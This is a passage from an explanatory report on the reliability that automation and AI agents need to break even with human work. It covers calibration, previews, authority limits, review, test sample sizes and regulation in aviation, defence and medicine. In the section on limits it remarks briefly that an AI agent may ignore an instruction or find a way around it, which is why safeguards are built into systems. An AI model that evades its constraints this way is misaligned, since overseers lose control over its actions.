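Training may work better. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports that rewarding an agent for predicting its results accurately made its confidence usable as an early warning of failure in two text-based environments. However, the agent learned to predict which tasks it would fail, but not which attempts at a task would fail, so its confidence would probably help more in choosing what to delegate than in deciding which results to accept.

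Even good calibration can fail on unfamiliar cases. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) used trivia questions to calibrate a filter for a language model's answers. The filter released an answer only if its estimated chance of being right was above 65 percent, so no more than about 35 percent of released answers should have been wrong. The error rate was 23 percent on new questions from the same collection, but 63 percent on factual questions from a different collection. Automatic grading inflated both figures by rejecting some correct answers, but a partial human check found about as many of these grading errors in each collection, so they probably don't explain the gap.

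The filter's scores did not show that they had stopped being accurate. A designer can reduce this risk by withdrawing the system's autonomy when conditions change, for example when the yard opens a new gate, and restoring it once there are enough new results to recalibrate.

### Training for the team's performance

If a person handles the uncertain cases, the system's accuracy on those cases matters less. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020) therefore argue in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* that developers should train a model for how well it and its user perform together, even if its overall accuracy falls. Suppose a second routing agent is right on only 78 percent of routes, but has high confidence in 70 percent of them and gets 95 percent of those right. Acting on the high-confidence routes saves 350 minutes per 100 trucks, 50 more than the first agent.

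Bansal and colleagues tested the idea with two kinds of model on two artificial datasets and four real ones, which covered loans, credit risk, reoffending and deaths in hospital. They assumed that a user accepts the model's answer if its confidence is at least

a − λ/(1 + β)

and otherwise solves the case alone. Here a is the user's own accuracy, λ is the cost of solving a case, β is the loss from a mistake, and a correct answer is worth 1. In the main tests the user was always right, solving a case cost 0.5 and a mistake lost 1, so the user accepted answers with at least 75 percent confidence.

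The new training raised the team's expected score in 10 of 12 comparisons. But the expected score rises when a model is more confident in a right answer. When Bansal and colleagues counted only whether each decision was right and any penalties it incurred, the score fell in nine comparisons, including all eight with real data. No people took part, so the tests can't show whether real users would follow the acceptance rule. The argument for training the model this way is still plausible, but these results don't justify giving up accuracy for it.

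### Previews and undo

A preview shows a person what the system is about to do early enough for them to stop it, while undo reverses an action afterwards. Previews take time on every case, whereas undo takes time only after an error. But with undo, someone has to notice the error before it does harm.

Suppose a one-minute preview lets the dispatcher in the freight yard stop 80 percent of bad routes, losing only 5 minutes on each one she stops. The average loss from a bad route falls from 90 minutes to 22, and the break-even reliability falls from 90 to 72 percent. If she has no preview but can call trucks back, and she notices half the bad routes in time and spends 15 minutes reversing each, the break-even reliability is 84 percent. On these figures, the preview is the better choice until the agent is right about 97 percent of the time. Above that, previewing good routes takes more time than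 the preview saves by stopping more errors.

Designers can often make an action reversible by delaying it. An email program can hold a message for 30 seconds before sending it, and a database can hide a deleted record for a month before erasing it. An agent could then take reversible steps on its own and ask for approval before taking others. If it asks too often, people may start approving requests without reading them, so it makes sense for it to ask only before actions that could do serious harm and would be hard to reverse.

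### Limits on authority

A limit rules out certain actions however confident the system is. *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews* (Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues) tested such a limit in a flight simulator with 28 people. Each participant identified ships while an automated pilot flew the aircraft, which took damage if it came within range of an enemy ship. One version of the pilot followed a fixed search pattern, and the participant had to steer it away from danger. The other had a safety limit that was supposed to keep it out of range.

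The aircraft took almost no damage with either version when there were few ships, but with many ships the limit reduced damage considerably, although missions took longer. Occasionally the software could find no route that satisfied the limit, and the aircraft flew into range without warning and took damage unless the participant intervened. A limit like this therefore needs an alarm for when the software can't satisfy it.

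Participants may also have known less about their surroundings when the limit was on. When there were many ships, 44 percent correctly answered a question about the scene with the limit on, compared with 70 percent with it off. But Agbeyibor and colleagues asked a different question in each condition. One was how many red targets had appeared and the other was which part of the search area was emptiest, and the second may have been harder.

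Limits on what an agent may do lower its break-even reliability most when rare errors cause most of the loss. In the earlier example, where one bad route in a hundred causes a collision that loses 1,000 minutes, the agent breaks even at 64 percent. Forbidding it to use the crossings where trucks could collide reduces this to 40 percent. If the resulting detours cut the gain from a good route from 10 minutes to 8, break-even is 46 percent, still much lower than 64.

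Similar limits for AI agents include read-only access and spending caps. Building these into the systems the agent uses is safer than writing them in its instructions, because an agent may ignore an instruction or find a way around it.

### Balancing false alarms and misses

The best setting for an alarm depends on whether a person or a machine responds to it. Suppose a collision alarm catches 45 of 50 dangers and gives 95 false alarms on a sensitive setting, but catches 40 and gives 20 false alarms on a stricter one. If drivers respond to 70 percent of alarms on the sensitive setting, because so many are false, and 90 percent on the stricter one, they will respond to about 32 dangers with the sensitive setting and 36 with the stricter one.

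If the software brakes by itself, the sensitive setting stops the car for five more dangers than the strict one but also causes 75 more needless stops. When designing an alert, engineers have to allow for false alarms making drivers less likely to respond, but for automatic brakes they have to count the full harm of each needless stop. A supplier that turns an alert into an automatic brake should therefore choose the threshold again.

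### Showing confidence, reasons and context

People can use a confidence score to decide how far to trust an answer, but it doesn't help them check the answer. Such scores made little difference in Bartlett and McCarley's dot experiments, and the quiz teams that relied on them did poorly. Explanations that pointed to specific clues helped those teams more.

Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023), in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, instead gave people the background they needed to judge for themselves. In one part of the study, 90 participants decided whether a probe should attempt to land on Mars, with advice from an AI that was right 60 percent of the time. The experimenters didn't tell them that the AI failed in particular weather conditions. Some participants saw only charts of the proposed flight path. Others first saw information about satellites,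 weather and the angle of entry, and some of these also had to answer questions about it.

When the AI was wrong, participants with this context agreed with it significantly less often (p = 0.0006), but they still did so roughly 40 percent of the time. They also reported more effort and had no time limit, so the same display might help less in a busy control room.

The weather information also helped participants judge the landing itself, so they may have rejected bad advice without learning where the AI tended to fail. An experimenter could separate these explanations by telling some participants that the AI fails in certain weather and giving others only the background information.

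### Who judges first

Everyone in the Mars experiment gave a verdict before seeing the AI's. People who judge first can't copy the machine's mistakes, so their errors are more independent of the machine's and a second look is more useful. But they also do all the work they would do alone. Seeing the machine's answer first can save time, but it can also lead people to accept its mistakes.

Söffker and Shyshova (2025), in *Reliability or ethics*, report an experiment in which people had a few seconds to identify objects in road scenes. They made errors in about 20 percent of cases when an AI marked the objects first, and in about 30 percent when they judged first and then reconsidered any disagreement with the AI. People who worked alone made errors in 15 percent of cases when they had six or eight seconds, fewer than in either condition with the AI, but in 38 percent when they had ten seconds.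 That increase is hard to explain and makes the comparison with unaided work unreliable.

Söffker and Shyshova conclude that the AI did best alone, with errors in 11 percent of cases, but they calculated that figure from a standard object-detection score rather than by counting wrong answers in the experiment. In the 3,390 cases where the AI went first, people accepted 295 of its wrong answers and correctly changed another 496. If the AI was wrong in all of those 791 cases, its own error rate was at least 23 percent, and human review improved the result slightly.

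The experiment gives some support for letting the machine go first when people have only seconds to decide. It provides little evidence about slower decisions, such as a diagnosis, where having the person judge independently first may be worth the extra time.

### Changing the level during the work

Whether adaptive automation should take over more work when people are busy depends on the kind of automation. In the drone experiments, alarms that were 60 percent reliable helped pilots at low workload but made them miss more failures at high workload. The safety limit that Agbeyibor and colleagues tested reduced damage mainly when there were many ships. A busy person has to attend to an alarm, whereas the limit usually worked without their attention. At busy times, a designer might therefore switch off unreliable alerts and turn on automation that can act safely within limits.

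Each change in the level of automation takes effort, because the person has to learn what the automation has been doing and who is now responsible. If the dispatcher needs 5 minutes to adjust whenever the agent takes over or hands back control, four changes an hour cancel a saving of 20 minutes. Separate thresholds for taking over and handing back control can prevent frequent switching. For example, the agent could take over when the yard holds 30 trucks and hand back control only when the number falls below 20. Letting the dispatcher make the switch herself avoids surprises but gives her another decision to make when she is busiest.

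### When a human check is only nominal

Requiring a person to approve everything an unreliable system does helps only if that person has the time, information and skill to recognise an error, and can stop the action.

Suppose an agent completes 100 tasks, ten of them wrongly, and each uncaught error wastes 200 minutes. Carefully reviewing every task for 15 minutes takes 1,500 minutes in total. If this catches nine errors, it saves 1,800 minutes, not counting the time to fix them. A hurried review of 3 minutes per task that catches one error takes 300 minutes and saves 200, so it is worse than no review. Developers who assume that the reviewer will catch mistakes may also release a less reliable system.

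The main argument for leaving the final decision to people anyway, as Söffker and Shyshova describe it, is that only people can bear moral and legal responsibility. That is a good reason to make someone answerable for the system, but it doesn't follow that a person should approve every action. Someone who has to approve 200 decisions an hour has 18 seconds for each and can't take meaningful responsibility for them. The manager who sets that pace, along with the confidence threshold and limits, has much more control over the harm the system does. Some decisions, such as the use of lethal force, may still call for a person's judgement every time, but that person needs enough time and information to be able to refuse.

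## Setting and testing a reliability requirement

To set a reliability requirement, a developer first decides what counts as an error and how serious each kind is. A developer who leaves this until after testing may be tempted to choose the definition that gives the best score. The developer then measures how well people do without the automation, estimates the gains and losses, and calculates the break-even point with a margin for uncertainty. Finally, the developer tests the automation alone and then with the people who will use it.

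### From errors and costs to a requirement

The list of errors should include failures to act. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends a hazard analysis method that considers four ways a system can cause harm: by not acting, by acting when it shouldn't, by acting too early, too late or in the wrong order, and by continuing too long or stopping too soon. In the freight yard, the routing agent could leave a truck standing, send it to a closed gate, send it before the lane is clear, or hold it for too long. One team applied this method to an uncrewed aircraft flown by a neural network, after the mandatory safety reviews but before the flight tests, and found 50 more safety-critical issues. Some involved unclear procedures for handing control between the software and a person.

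The Department of Defense recommends basing the human-only baseline on existing standards for human operators, but acknowledges that these may not exist or may not suit a new kind of system. The developer also has to consider what would happen without the automation. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested IDx-DR, software that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The paper cites studies in which ophthalmologists examining patients' eyes detected between 33 and 73 percent of cases. But fewer than half of people with diabetes have eye examinations as often as doctors recommend, so for many patients the alternative to the software is no examination.

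The margin should reflect how uncertain the estimates of time saved and lost are. Suppose a trial in the freight yard suggests that a good route saves 10 minutes, a bad one loses 40, and watching the agent takes 1 minute per route. The break-even reliability is then 41/50, or 82 percent. If the data are also consistent with a saving of only 8 minutes and a loss of 60, break-even could reach 61/68, or about 90 percent. The yard could therefore require 90 percent reliability, with a separate limit on collisions, such as fewer than one in 10,000 routes.

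### How many trials a test needs

The simplest test is a run of trials without a failure. If a system's true reliability is R, and its trials are independent, the chance that it succeeds n times in a row is Rⁿ. To show that reliability is above R with confidence C, the tester chooses n so that a system with reliability R would pass no more than 1 − C of the time:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R), rounded up

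For example, a system that is 90 percent reliable has only a 4.7 percent chance of succeeding 29 times in a row, so 29 straight successes support a claim of more than 90 percent reliability at 95 percent confidence. The table also gives the number of trials needed if the tester allows one failure.

| Reliability to demonstrate | Trials with no failures | Trials with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 70 percent | 9 | 14 |
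| 90 percent | 29 | 46 |
| 95 percent | 59 | 93 |
| 99 percent | 299 | 473 |

One failure in 29 trials supports a claim of only about 85 percent reliability. The tester needs to decide before starting how many failures to allow. A tester who plans 29 trials but extends the test to 46 whenever there is one failure would pass a 90 percent reliable system about 7 percent of the time instead of 5. Starting again after each failure is worse, because a 90 percent reliable system has a 38 percent chance of passing at least once in ten attempts at a run of 29. If the developer has fixed the fault, it is reasonable to start again, but with new test cases.

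Many good systems also fail these short tests. A system that is 95 percent reliable would pass the 29-trial test only 23 percent of the time, and one that is 99 percent reliable would pass 75 percent of the time. A developer who wants a fair chance of passing needs a system much more reliable than required or a longer test that allows some failures.

For rare errors, the number of error-free trials needed is roughly three divided by the highest acceptable error rate. To show that the routing agent causes fewer than one collision in 10,000 routes, the yard would need almost 30,000 routes without a collision.

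### Independent and representative trials

The formula assumes that the trials are independent. Running an AI agent 29 times on the same task shows how reliably it does that task, but provides little evidence about other tasks. Errors may also cluster, for instance because rain affects every route on the same shift. If each shift contributes m trials whose results have a correlation of ρ, n trials provide only about as much information as n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ten shifts of 30 routes each and a correlation of 0.1, the 300 routes are equivalent to about 77 independent ones.

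The test cases also have to resemble the real work. If the agent is right on 98 percent of easy routes and 80 percent of hard ones, it will score 96 percent on a test where 10 percent of the routes are hard. In a yard where 40 percent are hard, it will be right only 91 percent of the time.

IDx-DR also did worse in its trial, where it missed 13 percent of cases, than in a laboratory dataset, where an almost identical version missed 3 percent. Abràmoff and colleagues suggest several reasons. In the trial, clinic staff with four hours' training took the software's photographs, while expert photographers took the wider, three-dimensional images that determined the correct diagnosis. The trial also selected patients less narrowly than laboratory studies do.

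The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires testers to keep an independent dataset that developers never see. The dataset must represent the conditions of use and also include cases unlike those in the training data. This makes it harder for developers to tune a system to the test, although testers still have to predict which unfamiliar cases will matter.

Even with good test cases, small differences in reliability are hard to detect. Comparing two versions of a system that are 90 and 92 percent reliable takes about 3,200 trials of each for an 80 percent chance of finding a difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Comparing 70 with 90 percent takes only about 60 of each. Abràmoff and colleagues planned for 149 patients with the disease to distinguish a detection rate of 85 percent from one of 75 percent. They needed 682 people without the disease to detect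 a smaller difference, between correctly identifying 82.5 and 77.5 percent of them as disease-free.

### Testing the automation with people

The next tests depend on the automation's role. When a person makes each decision, the Department of Defense recommends testing whether the interface presents the system's advice well enough for an informed choice. When a person supervises, testers should check whether the system detects anomalies and alerts the supervisor, and whether the supervisor responds effectively. When nobody is involved, testers should focus on whether the system makes accurate decisions within the limits of its instructions. An autonomous teammate usually needs the supervision tests, but testers also have to measure how its actions affect the person's share of the work.

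The department's manual lists useful measures for such tests, including how often the system does something unintended, whether users can predict its actions, and whether they recognise and react to unexpected behaviour in time. Testers should also record what people check and correct.

The most direct test for the yard would be to run some shifts with the agent and others without it, in random order, and compare the total time lost. This would show whether one agent helps one group of dispatchers, but not whether teammates in general must be more reliable than decision aids.

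### An experiment that could settle the threshold

A simulated freight yard would be a good place to compare the two roles. Each participant would first direct all the trucks alone until their performance stopped improving. They would then work with the agent in one role and at one level of reliability. A final session alone would show any further effect of practice. Hillesheim's experiment with 48 players could not establish a break-even point because it lacked sessions without the agent. The software should also run the yard alone, to show whether people improve on its performance.

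In the decision aid version, the agent would propose each route and wait for approval. In the teammate version, it would send the truck immediately, and the participant could reroute it. The experimenter would choose in advance which trucks get a bad route and what is wrong with each one. Assigning errors to particular trucks instead of particular moments would keep the errors the same in both versions, even when participants' decisions change the traffic.

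Reliability levels of 60, 75, 90 and 97 percent would give eight groups. Each person should stay in one group, because someone who has just worked with a 60 percent reliable agent will probably check a 97 percent reliable one unusually often.

Forty people per group, or 320 in total, might be enough. This assumes that performance improves by 0.7 standard deviations for every ten percentage points of reliability, as Rein and colleagues found for decision aids, and that the agent's effect varies between individuals by about one standard deviation. The experiment would then estimate each role's break-even point to within about three percentage points, and the difference between roles to within about four, if both points were near the middle of the range. It could easily distinguish break-even points of 70 and 90 percent, but not 90 and 92 percent.

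To separate the effect of the role from the effect of the severity of errors, half the participants would work in a yard where they could turn a misrouted truck back at any time. The other half would work in a yard where a misrouted truck would block a lane for several minutes. This would double the number of groups to 16 and participants to 640. If the two roles had similar thresholds in each yard, but both thresholds were higher where trucks blocked the lane, the severity of errors would explain the difference. If the teammate needed to be more reliable in both yards, the role would matter too.

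Participants also need time to form habits. In Schuler and Yang's experiment, the share of alarms that people acted on without looking almost doubled over 100 trials. A single session might therefore show only how people treat an unfamiliar system. Ten one-hour sessions over several weeks would be better, with the main comparison based on the last five.

Finally, extra groups in each role should work with an agent that makes no errors for several sessions and then makes a serious one. Only the first failure is a surprise, so each person provides one useful observation. With 40 people in a group, the estimate of how many would catch the error could be wrong by about 15 percentage points in either direction. A more precise estimate would require more people rather than more trials per person.

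### What simulation can replace

A simulation can replace trucks and aircraft more easily than it can replace people. In a simulated yard, participants can work with an unreliable agent without anyone getting hurt, and the experimenter can give every participant the same traffic. Simulated people are less useful for estimating break-even because they do only what the modeller expects. Hillesheim's simulated players, for instance, coped far worse with errors than real players did.

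Simulation is most useful for conditions that are too rare or dangerous to test otherwise. It can also run faster than real time, so the yard could simulate all 30,000 required routes in an afternoon. But those routes would show only that the agent avoids collisions in the simulated yard. If the simulation leaves out the glare of the evening sun on the agent's cameras, running more routes won't reveal any collisions the glare could cause.

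The Department of Defense therefore treats simulation as a complement to live testing, not a replacement. It recommends comparing both the average and the variation of simulated results with those of real ones. The yard could use simulation to find the situations in which the agent is most likely to fail, then reproduce a sample of them with real trucks at low speed.

### Watching for drift after release

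A system that passed its tests may become less reliable when the work or the software changes. Users are often slow to notice, so the yard should regularly check a random sample of routes. Dispatchers' reports are not enough, because they leave out the bad routes that nobody noticed.

Suppose the agent normally gets 5 percent of routes wrong. The yard checks 100 routes each month and investigates if it finds ten or more errors. This rule causes a false alarm in about 3 percent of months. If the error rate doubles, the yard has only a 55 percent chance of noticing in a given month. Checking 300 routes, with a threshold of 23 errors, raises that chance to about 93 percent with roughly the same rate of false alarms.

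Some changes should prompt a new test even if no errors have appeared. The Department of Defense manual calls for a plan to identify changes in a system's design or surroundings that may require further testing. It also recommends being able to return to an earlier version or a safer mode. When developers adapted an autonomous system for diabetic eye disease to a cheaper, handheld camera with lower contrast, researchers tested it again with 626 people (*Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI*, 2024).

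The yard also needs to monitor how well its dispatchers catch errors. As before, a bad route loses 5 minutes if the dispatcher catches it and 90 if she misses it. The agent then breaks even at 72 percent reliability if she catches 80 percent of bad routes, but at 88 percent if she catches only 30 percent. If her catch rate fell from 80 to 30 percent, an agent that stayed 80 percent reliable would go from helping to doing harm.

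### Aviation: levels of human involvement

In its guidance, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) classifies AI by how much authority it has. Level 1 AI assists people, Level 2 AI cooperates or collaborates with them, and Level 3 AI is advanced automation, where the user may supervise from a distance or be absent. EASA describes Level 2 as human-AI teaming and includes in it systems that make decisions automatically under human oversight, so an autonomous teammate can belong to Level 2 or Level 3.

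Formal rules are at an earlier stage than this guidance. EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). The proposal contains general specifications for trustworthy AI at Levels 1 and 2. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply these specifications to particular areas of aviation. Level 3 appeared in a draft of EASA's concept paper that was open for comment until 12 August 2026.

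EASA expects the first proposal to maintain the current level of safety. This standard resembles a human-only baseline, but it applies to the whole aviation system and doesn't require a pilot to perform better with a particular aid. The potential harm affects how much evidence a developer needs. *EASA AI Concept Paper*, an essay that explains the scheme, reports that each system gets an assurance level based on the damage its failure could do. If so, a Level 1 aid that warns of collisions could face stricter demands than a Level 2 system that plans cabin cleaning.

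### Defence: acting systems and severe harm

US defence guidance also separates systems that act from those that advise. The Department of Defense guidebook covers autonomous military systems that act physically in the world and excludes decision aids that don't. The department's companion guidebook, *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), covers AI-enabled systems more generally. The department's manual on operational testing concentrates on systems trained with labelled examples and does not yet apply to generative AI or reinforcement learning, so it leaves out agents built on language models.

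The guidebook recommends that autonomous systems meet or exceed human performance. That standard compares the machine alone with a person alone. It leaves out the time someone has to spend watching the machine, so a system could meet the standard and still not break even. The guidebook also suggests certifying a system one task at a time, as the military does with trainees, so a system could start with the tasks it does well.

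The rules for weapons depend on how severe the harm could be. A department directive distinguishes weapons that can select and engage targets on their own from those that engage only targets an operator has selected. It aims to reduce both the probability and the consequences of failures that could lead to unintended attacks. If a system needs the directive's special review, senior officials must approve it before formal development and again before use. A weapon that improved a unit's average performance could still fail this review because of one kind of rare error.

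### Medicine: assisting a doctor or replacing the reading

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, expects different evidence for software that assists a doctor than for software that makes the diagnosis. For software that marks possible abnormalities on a scan for a radiologist to judge, it generally expects evidence that radiologists do better with the software than without it, meaning that the aid has passed break-even. IDx-DR gives a result without a doctor interpreting the image, so its trial compared the software's results with the correct diagnoses.

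Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. Staff with no experience photographing eyes operated the system. Three expert readers determined from separate images whether each person had more than mild disease. The company that made IDx-DR funded the trial, and Abràmoff was a director and shareholder, but an outside firm locked the software and kept the results from the company until the end.

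| Measure | Had to be shown to exceed | Preset target | Result | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of diseased patients detected | 75% | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% |
| Share of other patients correctly cleared | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% |

The trial met both targets, but the true detection rate could still be below 85 percent, since the interval extends down to about 82. The main analysis of 819 people also left out 33 whose photographs the software rejected as too poor to use, and ten of those 33 had the disease. If these ten count as missed, the software detected 173 of 208 cases, or 83 percent. They should count as missed if a clinic sends such patients home, but not if it refers them to a specialist.

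The FDA authorised IDx-DR in 2018, partly on the basis of this trial. The requirements were based more on the harm from errors than on break-even. Abràmoff and colleagues treat detection as a patient safety issue, because a missed case may go untreated. A false positive leads to an unnecessary referral, but the specialist can correct the mistake before treatment.

A rough calculation suggests that the break-even detection rate was much lower than the target. Suppose half of patients see an ophthalmologist who detects 73 percent of cases, and the rest see nobody. Doctors then find about 37 percent of all cases, and software that examined everyone would match them by detecting the same share. If every patient already saw such an ophthalmologist, the software would have to detect 73 percent. It might need to do even better, because a specialist can notice other diseases. The software was not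 designed to look for glaucoma, and it flagged only five of the 11 people in the trial who had a possible sign of it.

Three autonomous systems for diabetic eye disease now have FDA clearance, according to Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*. Physics World's *Commercial AI system enables autonomous detection of vision-threatening diabetic retinopathy* reports that one of them, EyeArt, had a preset detection target of more than 90 percent. That target is five points higher than the one for IDx-DR, although both systems have the same role.
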